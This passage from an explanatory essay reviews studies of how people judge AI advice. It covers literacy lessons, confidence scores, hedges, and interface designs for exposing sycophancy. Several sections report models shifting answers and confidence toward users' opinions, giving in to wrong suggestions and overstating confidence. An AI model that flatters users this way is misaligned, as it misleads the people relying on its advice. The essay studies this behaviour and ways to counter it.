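Blanket scepticism nearly halves the wrong advice that the owner accepts, but it doesn't change how well they tell right advice from wrong (d′). When half the advice is wrong, the owner's correct decisions still rise from 70% to 74%. When only a tenth is wrong, they fall from 86% to 75%, because out of every 100 pieces of advice the owner rejects about two more wrong ones but also 13 or 14 more right ones.

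In this example, blanket scepticism does more good than harm only if more than about 39% of the advice is wrong. Many experimenters make half of the advice wrong to observe enough mistakes, which makes scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant. Even a sycophantic assistant may be right too often for blanket scepticism to help. In the earlier example of 100 owners, only 28% of the approvals were wrong at a sycophancy rate of 0.5.

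In these percentages, every mistake counts the same. By that measure, an owner whose assistant is wrong a tenth of the time would be right 90% of the time by accepting everything, slightly more often than after real learning. But closing on Mondays by mistake may do far more harm than ignoring a good suggestion. With a tenth of the advice wrong, blanket scepticism is worthwhile if accepting a wrong piece does about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Rejecting good advice can also be the worse mistake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting sound evidence for Covid vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G towers cause the disease.

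The best cut-off for accepting an AI's advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A user who learns that an AI is sycophantic has reason to use a stricter cut-off for its approvals, but not for its objections. Some of the approvals they then reject will be right, and they can avoid this only by finding another sign of which approvals to believe. An experiment that pools approvals with objections cannot show whether people treat the two differently.

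### Lessons about chatbots

Reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses may make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

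Each student then tackled eight maths puzzles and saw ChatGPT's solution to each. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose from four others.

| | Brief introduction | Text on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

*The values of d′ are estimates from the group averages.*

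Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The longer text did not significantly change that share, but it significantly reduced acceptance of right suggestions. If the averages are accurate, discernment fell by half, which is worse than the blanket scepticism in the bakery example. But they may not be, because each group had fewer than 20 students and each student saw only four suggestions of each kind.

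Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, since such an aversion should also have made students reject more of the wrong suggestions. Students who read the longer text did reject wrong suggestions more often, by seven percentage points, but the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. Students who took more time over their decisions accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so thinking for longer did not clearly help either.

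Students usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong suggestion. They rejected 69 wrong suggestions and then solved the puzzle 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Counting every rejected error as a success therefore overstates what students gained from their scepticism.

The text may have failed because little in it was new to the students. Those who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly so about its limits. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks on which ChatGPT is reliable. They cite an earlier study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so a short text may sometimes work.

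Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French students aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. The students discussed common faults in the models' answers. They then worked in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory response, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

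Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the student could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the researchers did not tell the students this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
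| Used an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average d′ for choosing prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Students who attended the workshop rejected more of the incomplete prompts than other students did, but not significantly more of the complete ones. This looks more like discernment than blanket scepticism, although the difference in d′ was not statistically significant. The workshop had a clearer effect on how students judged the chatbot's answers. All the students were more likely to call an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, but this tendency was significantly stronger among those who had attended.

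Workshop students also seemed better at finding a good alternative when they rejected good advice, which would make rejecting it less harmful. When students who had not attended replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they used it, whereas workshop students' answers scored no lower.

The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in science ability. They also left out 27 students who attended the workshop but missed the test. The task partly involved judging prompts rather than advice. Still, this is better evidence for discernment than the Estonian study, because the students' doubts were concentrated where they were warranted.

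The evidence from *Train Yourself as an LLM* is more ambiguous. In its role-playing exercise, LLMimic, some participants played a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating model answers and choosing the responses that would earn the highest reward. Others watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended a featured hotel.

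The exercise reduced the chatbot's odds of persuading people by 42%, a result that only just reached statistical significance. Its success rate fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation, which the researchers considered ethical. They acknowledge that this looks like general resistance.

The study also reports signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). They also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. But the averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the exercise may have changed who refused. Participants also knew the payments were not real. A charity appeal has no right answer, so the study cannot provide a d′. The fall in persuasion across all three situations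 is stronger evidence than the differences in payments.

### The same problem with misinformation

Misinformation researchers have argued for years about whether scepticism also reduces belief in true stories, because many of them used to measure only belief in false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, citing Guay and colleagues (2022), insist that researchers must measure both. They describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Tags on particular false headlines did not lower belief in the untagged headlines.

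Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, online games that expose players to weakened forms of common misinformation techniques to help them resist the real thing. This approach is called psychological inoculation. Players had rated news items on a scale before and after the game. The researchers treated each point on the scale as the cut-off between "true" and "false", which let them measure discernment at every level of scepticism without the assumptions behind d′. When the true and false items were comparable, players rated more of both as false after the game, but their discernment did not improve.

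Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found much the same in new data. Four teams of psychology students repeated an earlier experiment, using 24 false tweets and eight true ones where the original had used 18 and three. In total, 353 people rated the tweets before and after playing either *Bad News* or Tetris. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. Their discernment, measured across all the cut-offs, did not improve. The game would have appeared successful in all four replications if only the false tweets had been considered.

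But a much larger analysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, came to the opposite conclusion. It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos both improved discernment without making people more sceptical in general. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop *Bad News*, so he has a stake in the result, but the analysis is large enough to be hard to dismiss. The games may work only in some versions and with some test items. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people can learn to resist manipulation without rejecting everything, but the earlier studies show that a fall in belief in falsehoods is not enough to establish that they have.

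Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested something closer to reading about sycophancy in the news than to playing a training game. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong realistic Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. The study used two versions of each type of post and a control group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

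In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four also reduced belief in true ones. In Poland, only the two fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, while four versions reduced belief in true ones. The results in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

The effect on belief depended on the kind of post. In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician behind a false claim reduced belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. News coverage that emphasised the threat of misinformation, without mentioning that most people seldom see it, reduced belief in true and false claims by nearly equal amounts. In Poland, the same kind of coverage made people worse at telling true claims from false. A story about GPT-4o's flattery that doesn't mention when chatbots give sound advice might likewise lower confidence in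 sound advice as well as in flattery.

Hoes and colleagues measured discernment by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones, and only the American fact-checks improved it. Subtraction is simpler than d′, but the result can rise when people just become more sceptical of everything. In the bakery example, blanket scepticism widens the gap between the share of right advice accepted and the share of wrong advice accepted from 40 to 48 percentage points, although d′ does not change. The fact-checks may therefore have improved discernment less than the subtraction implies.

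Hoes and colleagues also note that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, so a small loss of belief in true news could outweigh a larger drop in belief in falsehoods. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that is wrong a tenth of the time. But when they questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared. One post may do little lasting harm, although repeated coverage could renew the effect.

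### What to teach instead

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on spotting AI-generated images. The first listed common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections. The second illustrated the same errors with examples, and the third turned them into a game in which people had 30 seconds to find each one. The fourth gave people ten images to judge and told them whether they were right, but not what to look for. The fifth explained how image generators work. The people who took a lesson and a control group who took none then judged ten fake images and five real ones.

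| Lesson | Fake images recognised | Real images recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 |
| Hints with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 |
| Feedback without hints | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 |

*Results for 1,112 people in the United States. The values of d′ are estimates from the group averages.*

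Only the two sets of hints significantly increased the share of fakes that people recognised. The hints with examples raised it by 13 percentage points, while recognition of real images fell by 4. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. For the hints with examples, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 1. Going by the estimates of d′, people seem to have become both more discerning and somewhat more suspicious.

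That extra suspicion could lower accuracy outside the experiment, where fakes may be less common than the two-thirds in this test. If only a tenth of images were fake, people who had seen the hints with examples would classify 79.4% of all images correctly, compared with 81.7% for people who had no lesson and 81.6% for those who had seen the written hints. A lesson that improves discernment can therefore lead to slightly worse decisions if it also makes people too wary. Two weeks later, neither set of hints had a statistically significant benefit.

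The two successful lessons taught people what to look for. Practice with feedback used the same fake images as the hints with examples but left out the explanations, and people learned nothing measurable from it. Similarly, the fault-finding exercise by He and colleagues gave feedback but did not make people better at deciding when to follow an AI. Explaining how image generators work did not significantly help either, and the Estonian students learned how ChatGPT works without becoming more discerning.

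Feedback can still help when combined with instruction. When researchers added feedback exercises to *Bad News* and a similar game, players became better at telling real news from misinformation, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. People who practise only on falsehoods can do well by rejecting everything, whereas feedback on both true and false items shows them when they have been too suspicious. But the deepfake game offered both hints and feedback and had no significant effect, perhaps because people had so little time to look. Of these ingredients, specific cues have the best support, and the French workshop suggests that practice in acting on doubts may also help.

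Teaching people to spot sycophancy is harder, because undeserved agreement has no visible flaw like a merged finger. The bakery owner could instead learn to test for it, for example by arguing the opposite case in a new chat to see whether the AI agrees with that too. The French students learned a related skill when they practised rewriting prompts and asking follow-up questions, but Clerc and colleagues deliberately left sycophancy out of the workshop.

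A lesson of this kind would be worth testing with an assistant that is wrong roughly as often as in real use, and that approves in some replies and objects in others.

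## Can the interface show when agreement means something?

A developer could build a test for sycophancy into the product instead of teaching the bakery owner to run one. When the assistant calls the owner's reasoning sound, the screen could show how likely that verdict is to be right. It could also show whether the assistant would have given the same verdict if the owner had argued that Mondays make money. Most experiments with people have studied the first signal, but only the second would expose sycophancy.

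### What a confidence figure means

An AI's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives events a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of them should happen (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*).

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, marking 50 answers as 90% certain and 50 as 60% certain. It is calibrated if about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If only 35 of the first group are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers. Researchers often average these gaps across all the answers to get the expected calibration error, which is 10 points here if 30 of the second group are right.

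A calibrated figure can still be useless. An assistant that got 75 of the 100 questions right could mark every answer as 75% certain, and the owner couldn't tell which ones to doubt. To be useful, the figure must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Calibration doesn't rule out sycophancy. An assistant that always agrees with a user who is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it always displayed 70% confidence.

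### What people do with confidence scores

Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy tested confidence scores in 2020. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. If an assistant is right on 60% of the answers it marks as doubtful, someone who is right on 55% of the same questions loses accuracy by overruling it.

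Cao and colleagues tested whether the format of a model's confidence score matters. People judged 15 photographs of skin marks, three of them cancerous, then saw the model's verdict and could change their answer. The model was right about 12 of the 15. Some people saw no confidence score, while others saw a raw probability, a calibrated probability, or a calibrated score written as a frequency, such as a number of cases out of a hundred.

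Calibrating the probability did not significantly change how people relied on the model. The frequency format seemed to help them adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick with their first answer. People also preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so their willingness to switch depended on which answer they had given first. Cao and colleagues cite another study in which showing people any accuracy figure, even 50% on a two-way question, made them rely on an AI more, although 50% is no better than guessing.

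People may also give more weight to an AI's track record than to its stated confidence. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Relying on the track record makes sense when people can see outcomes, but the bakery owner usually can't.

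Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a few confident errors do lasting damage to trust. A badly calibrated score may therefore also lead users to ignore it after a few such errors, even when it is informative.

Many assistants display no confidence score, so users have to infer confidence from the wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This approach depends on the model's internal confidence being reliable, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in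 *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that reliable confidence estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier prediction systems.

### Putting the doubt in the right place

Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." signal an AI's confidence in words. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that these hedges lowered people's confidence in an AI's answers and made people accept fewer of them. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as a general shift that did not improve accuracy. But Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that first-person hedges did improve accuracy, apparently because people accepted fewer wrong answers. This does not prove that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because blanket scepticism can also improve accuracy.

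Poelitz and colleagues' experiment shows why the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out of 24 similar ones and places it on a board the person can't see. The AI's messages often just repeated the person's vague description, so they sounded like confirmation without showing that the AI had chosen the right piece.

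The researchers randomly assigned 210 people to five groups to judge these moves from the person's side. One group read the original message, and another read it with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups read the description with hedges on some moves. For one of these, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged moves where the AI's own stated uncertainty was high. The last group read the original message but could see the board.

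| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 |

*The values of d′, the measure of discernment, are estimates from the group averages.*

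Well-placed hedges helped people tell right moves from wrong ones about as much as seeing the board did. The AI's own hedges did not, because they were poorly placed. About 69% of them fell on wrong moves, but roughly 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so a hedge was only a weak sign that a move was wrong. People took these hedges seriously anyway, and when one fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

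No real product could use the well-placed hedges, because the researchers had to know the correct answers to place them. The precise description is more practical because it improved discernment by giving people something to check, without any estimate of confidence. In the same way, an assistant that writes "Monday's wages exceed Monday's takings by £90" gives the bakery owner more to check than one that writes "your reasoning is sound". However, the participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences.

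### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other changes to an assistant's replies. They asked 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two questions about the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers kept good and bad advice about equally common.

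A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the words the model was least sure of choosing highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group saw the reasoning but not the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

| Advice on the logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
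| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

*Only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The values of d′ are estimates from rounded figures.*

Highlighting and hiding the answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also seemed to accept less of the right advice. The reminder looks better because it did not reduce acceptance of right advice. It was also the only change that significantly improved appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice.

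But that result was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. A fixed reminder also applies equally to every answer, so users can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect people to stop noticing it over time.

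The jar questions show blanket scepticism most clearly. Hiding the final figure reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Their ability to tell helpful from unhelpful advice barely changed (d′ fell from 0.30 to 0.26, by my calculation from these rates).

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether their decisions were right. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had decided correctly. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports that every rhetorical style of AI advice it tested raised people's confidence, including Socratic questioning, which did not make their judgments more accurate.

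### Matching the support to the task

The best kind of support may depend on whether people can check it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing an AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident.

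The researchers then compared kinds of support in groups of 20 people, using an AI that was right on 60% of the questions. On the visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for each option found the right answer after 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and no kind of support clearly improved accuracy beyond the AI's answer alone.

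On LSAT questions, written explanations from ChatGPT worked much better. People who read them accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. People who read the explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, more than the AI did by itself, while people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right.

A reader can follow a verbal argument and find the faulty step, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their groups were small. Even with the best support, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

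An interface can also adapt to how much the user trusts the AI. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study saw a calibrated confidence figure with every diagnosis, but relied on the AI too much when their trust was high and too little when it was low. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Across their experiments with doctors and laypeople, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. People had to report their trust after every question, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour.

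### When the confidence bends too

Nothing in these experiments would have led the AI to flatter anyone. In an ordinary chat, the assistant's input includes the user's opinion, and both its answer and its confidence may shift towards that opinion.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how much the support expressed in a model's replies depends on the user's opinion. They wrote prompts about 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious, and varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. Other models then estimated, as a probability, how much support each prompt and each reply expressed. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the prompt's on a log-odds scale, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the reply's support doesn't change with the user's opinion, and 100 means it changes as much as the user's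 does.

In August 2026, the scores of leading models in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If a model with a score of 28 would express 50% support for a claim to a neutral user, it would express about 40% to someone who seemed 20% sure of it and about 60% to someone who seemed 80% sure.

Scores rose when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. On these tasks, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. At a score of 70, the same two users would get replies expressing about 27% and 73% support. A bakery owner who asks for a letter telling staff that Mondays lose money may therefore get less resistance than one who asks whether Mondays lose money.

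The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and every model scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's prompts than on the other's. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model never shifts toward the user's view.

A numerical confidence figure might warn users about some sycophantic errors. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) tested how well four models, all now old, predicted how conversations would end. When users suggested wrong answers, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model. But estimates of whether the models were right generally became more accurate when users made suggestions.

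The researchers improved the estimates further by accounting for whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. But they refitted their method for each group of users, according to how often that group's suggestions were right. A real product would not have this information about a new user. An estimate that assumes users are usually right would be too high for someone who is usually wrong.

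Sycophancy does not necessarily ruin calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model to be sycophantic raised its expected calibration error by only 0.6 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Asking the assistant how sure it is has another drawback, because models tend to report too much confidence in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that confidence was better calibrated when the same answer appeared in the user's message instead of the model's own reply. The bakery owner could therefore paste the assistant's verdict into a new chat and ask how likely it is to be right. It is probably wise not to endorse the verdict in that message, since that could invite sycophancy again.

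### Hiding the user's opinion

A more direct way to make agreement informative is to get an answer that the user's opinion could not have affected. The interface could remove the opinion from the prompt before the model answers, then show that answer beside the ordinary reply.

UK AISI's experiments on turning statements into questions come close to this. In one version, a separate model rewrote the user's statement as a question and passed only the question to the model that answered. In another, a single model saw the statement, rewrote it as a question and answered it. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the two-model version reduced sycophancy about 2.7 times as much as an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the single-model version 1.6 times as much. The two-model version may have worked better because the answering model never saw the original statement.

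Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, and less than the instruction did. Attributing an opinion to someone else therefore seems to help less than leaving it out. UK AISI recommends that developers add the rewriting step to the system prompt and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X. It tested only models, so it is not known whether people who receive these answers make better decisions.

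Hiding the answer from the user would not have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models seem to treat the opinion as information about the answer, so the interface has to remove the opinion itself.

The closest test with people is the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants learned far more from examples chosen without regard to their guess, but those examples came from a random draw, not from a model answering a question without seeing the person's guess.

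### Asking again with the opinion reversed

The interface could also open a separate chat and give the assistant the opposite of the user's opinion. In the earlier example of 100 owners who are each 60% sure, the assistant with a sycophancy rate of 0.5 approves 79 of their conclusions. Without a further test, those 79 owners should each be 72% sure.

Suppose the assistant automatically agrees on the same 50 questions whichever side it hears. It will then approve both sides for 50 owners, 30 of whom are right, so these owners should stay 60% sure. For another 29 owners, it will approve their conclusion and reject the opposite. Of these, 27 are right, so they should be 93% sure, as they would be if the assistant had never been sycophantic.

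The test works because rejecting the opposite conclusion is an objection, and sycophancy doesn't make objections less informative. If the assistant also objects automatically, it will sometimes reject both conclusions, which would reveal that fault to the owner too.

Researchers already use such comparisons to measure models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), for example, compares answers with and without the user's opinion. Turning the comparison into a signal for users would be harder. The interface would need at least two answers to each question, and more if the model's answers vary by chance. It would also have to write a fair opposite of what the user said, which is easier for a claim like "Mondays lose money" than for an account of a quarrel.

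Once it has the second answer, the interface could disclose that the first was adapted to the user's opinion. A message such as "Without your opinion, the assistant's answer was no" would be much more specific than a banner about sycophancy. Basing the message on a comparison of the two answers would also be safer than relying on the assistant's own account of whether it adapted. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, hedges were poorly placed because the AI was poor at detecting its own mistakes.

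| Design | Tests on models | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Turning statements into questions | Reduced sycophancy | None in these studies |
| Answering without the user's opinion | Removed the opinion's effect on accuracy | Only a related test, with random examples in a number puzzle |
| Asking again with the opinion reversed | Used to measure sycophancy | None in these studies |
| Disclosing that an answer was adapted | None in these studies | Only a related test, with tags on manipulative replies |

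The tags in the last row come from Smith and colleagues' experiment. They strongly reduced a chatbot's influence but relied on knowing the chatbot's hidden plan. A good test of these designs would include cases where the user is right, to check that people don't treat every adapted answer as wrong.

### What suppressing sycophancy can cost

Developers could instead train the model not to change its answers to match the user's opinion, which would make the extra answers unnecessary. But this training may also make the model less responsive to evidence.

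Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often four small open-weight models abandoned a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after receiving a relevant reference note. One model, for instance, credited a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky until it read a note about Max Bruch's concerto. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user's wrong suggestion 70.5% of the time and corrected itself after reading a note 60.7% of the time.

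The researchers then used four sets of questions to train each model to keep its right answers under pressure. This worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model got worse at using evidence. In the most striking case, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50 points. Training for both goals together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the models still failed to improve at both.

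Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models without retraining them. Warning models only about deferring to the user also made them less willing to accept answers from sources described as reliable. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 for four leading models. Removing a tiny set of internal connections that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections partly share a mechanism.

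*SycoBench-600* (2026) tested seven assistants on both right and wrong suggestions and reports that those more willing to change their answers were not necessarily better at choosing when to do so. Developers therefore need to measure how a model responds to good corrections as well as bad ones.

Hiding the user's opinion could avoid some of this problem, because it changes the prompt and leaves the model as responsive to evidence as before. But deciding what to hide is difficult. If the bakery owner writes that Mondays lose money because a supplier charges extra for early deliveries, the interface should remove the conclusion and keep the delivery charge. Rewriting the message as "Do Mondays lose money?" would prevent flattery, but it would also remove the delivery charge, the most important fact for answering the question.
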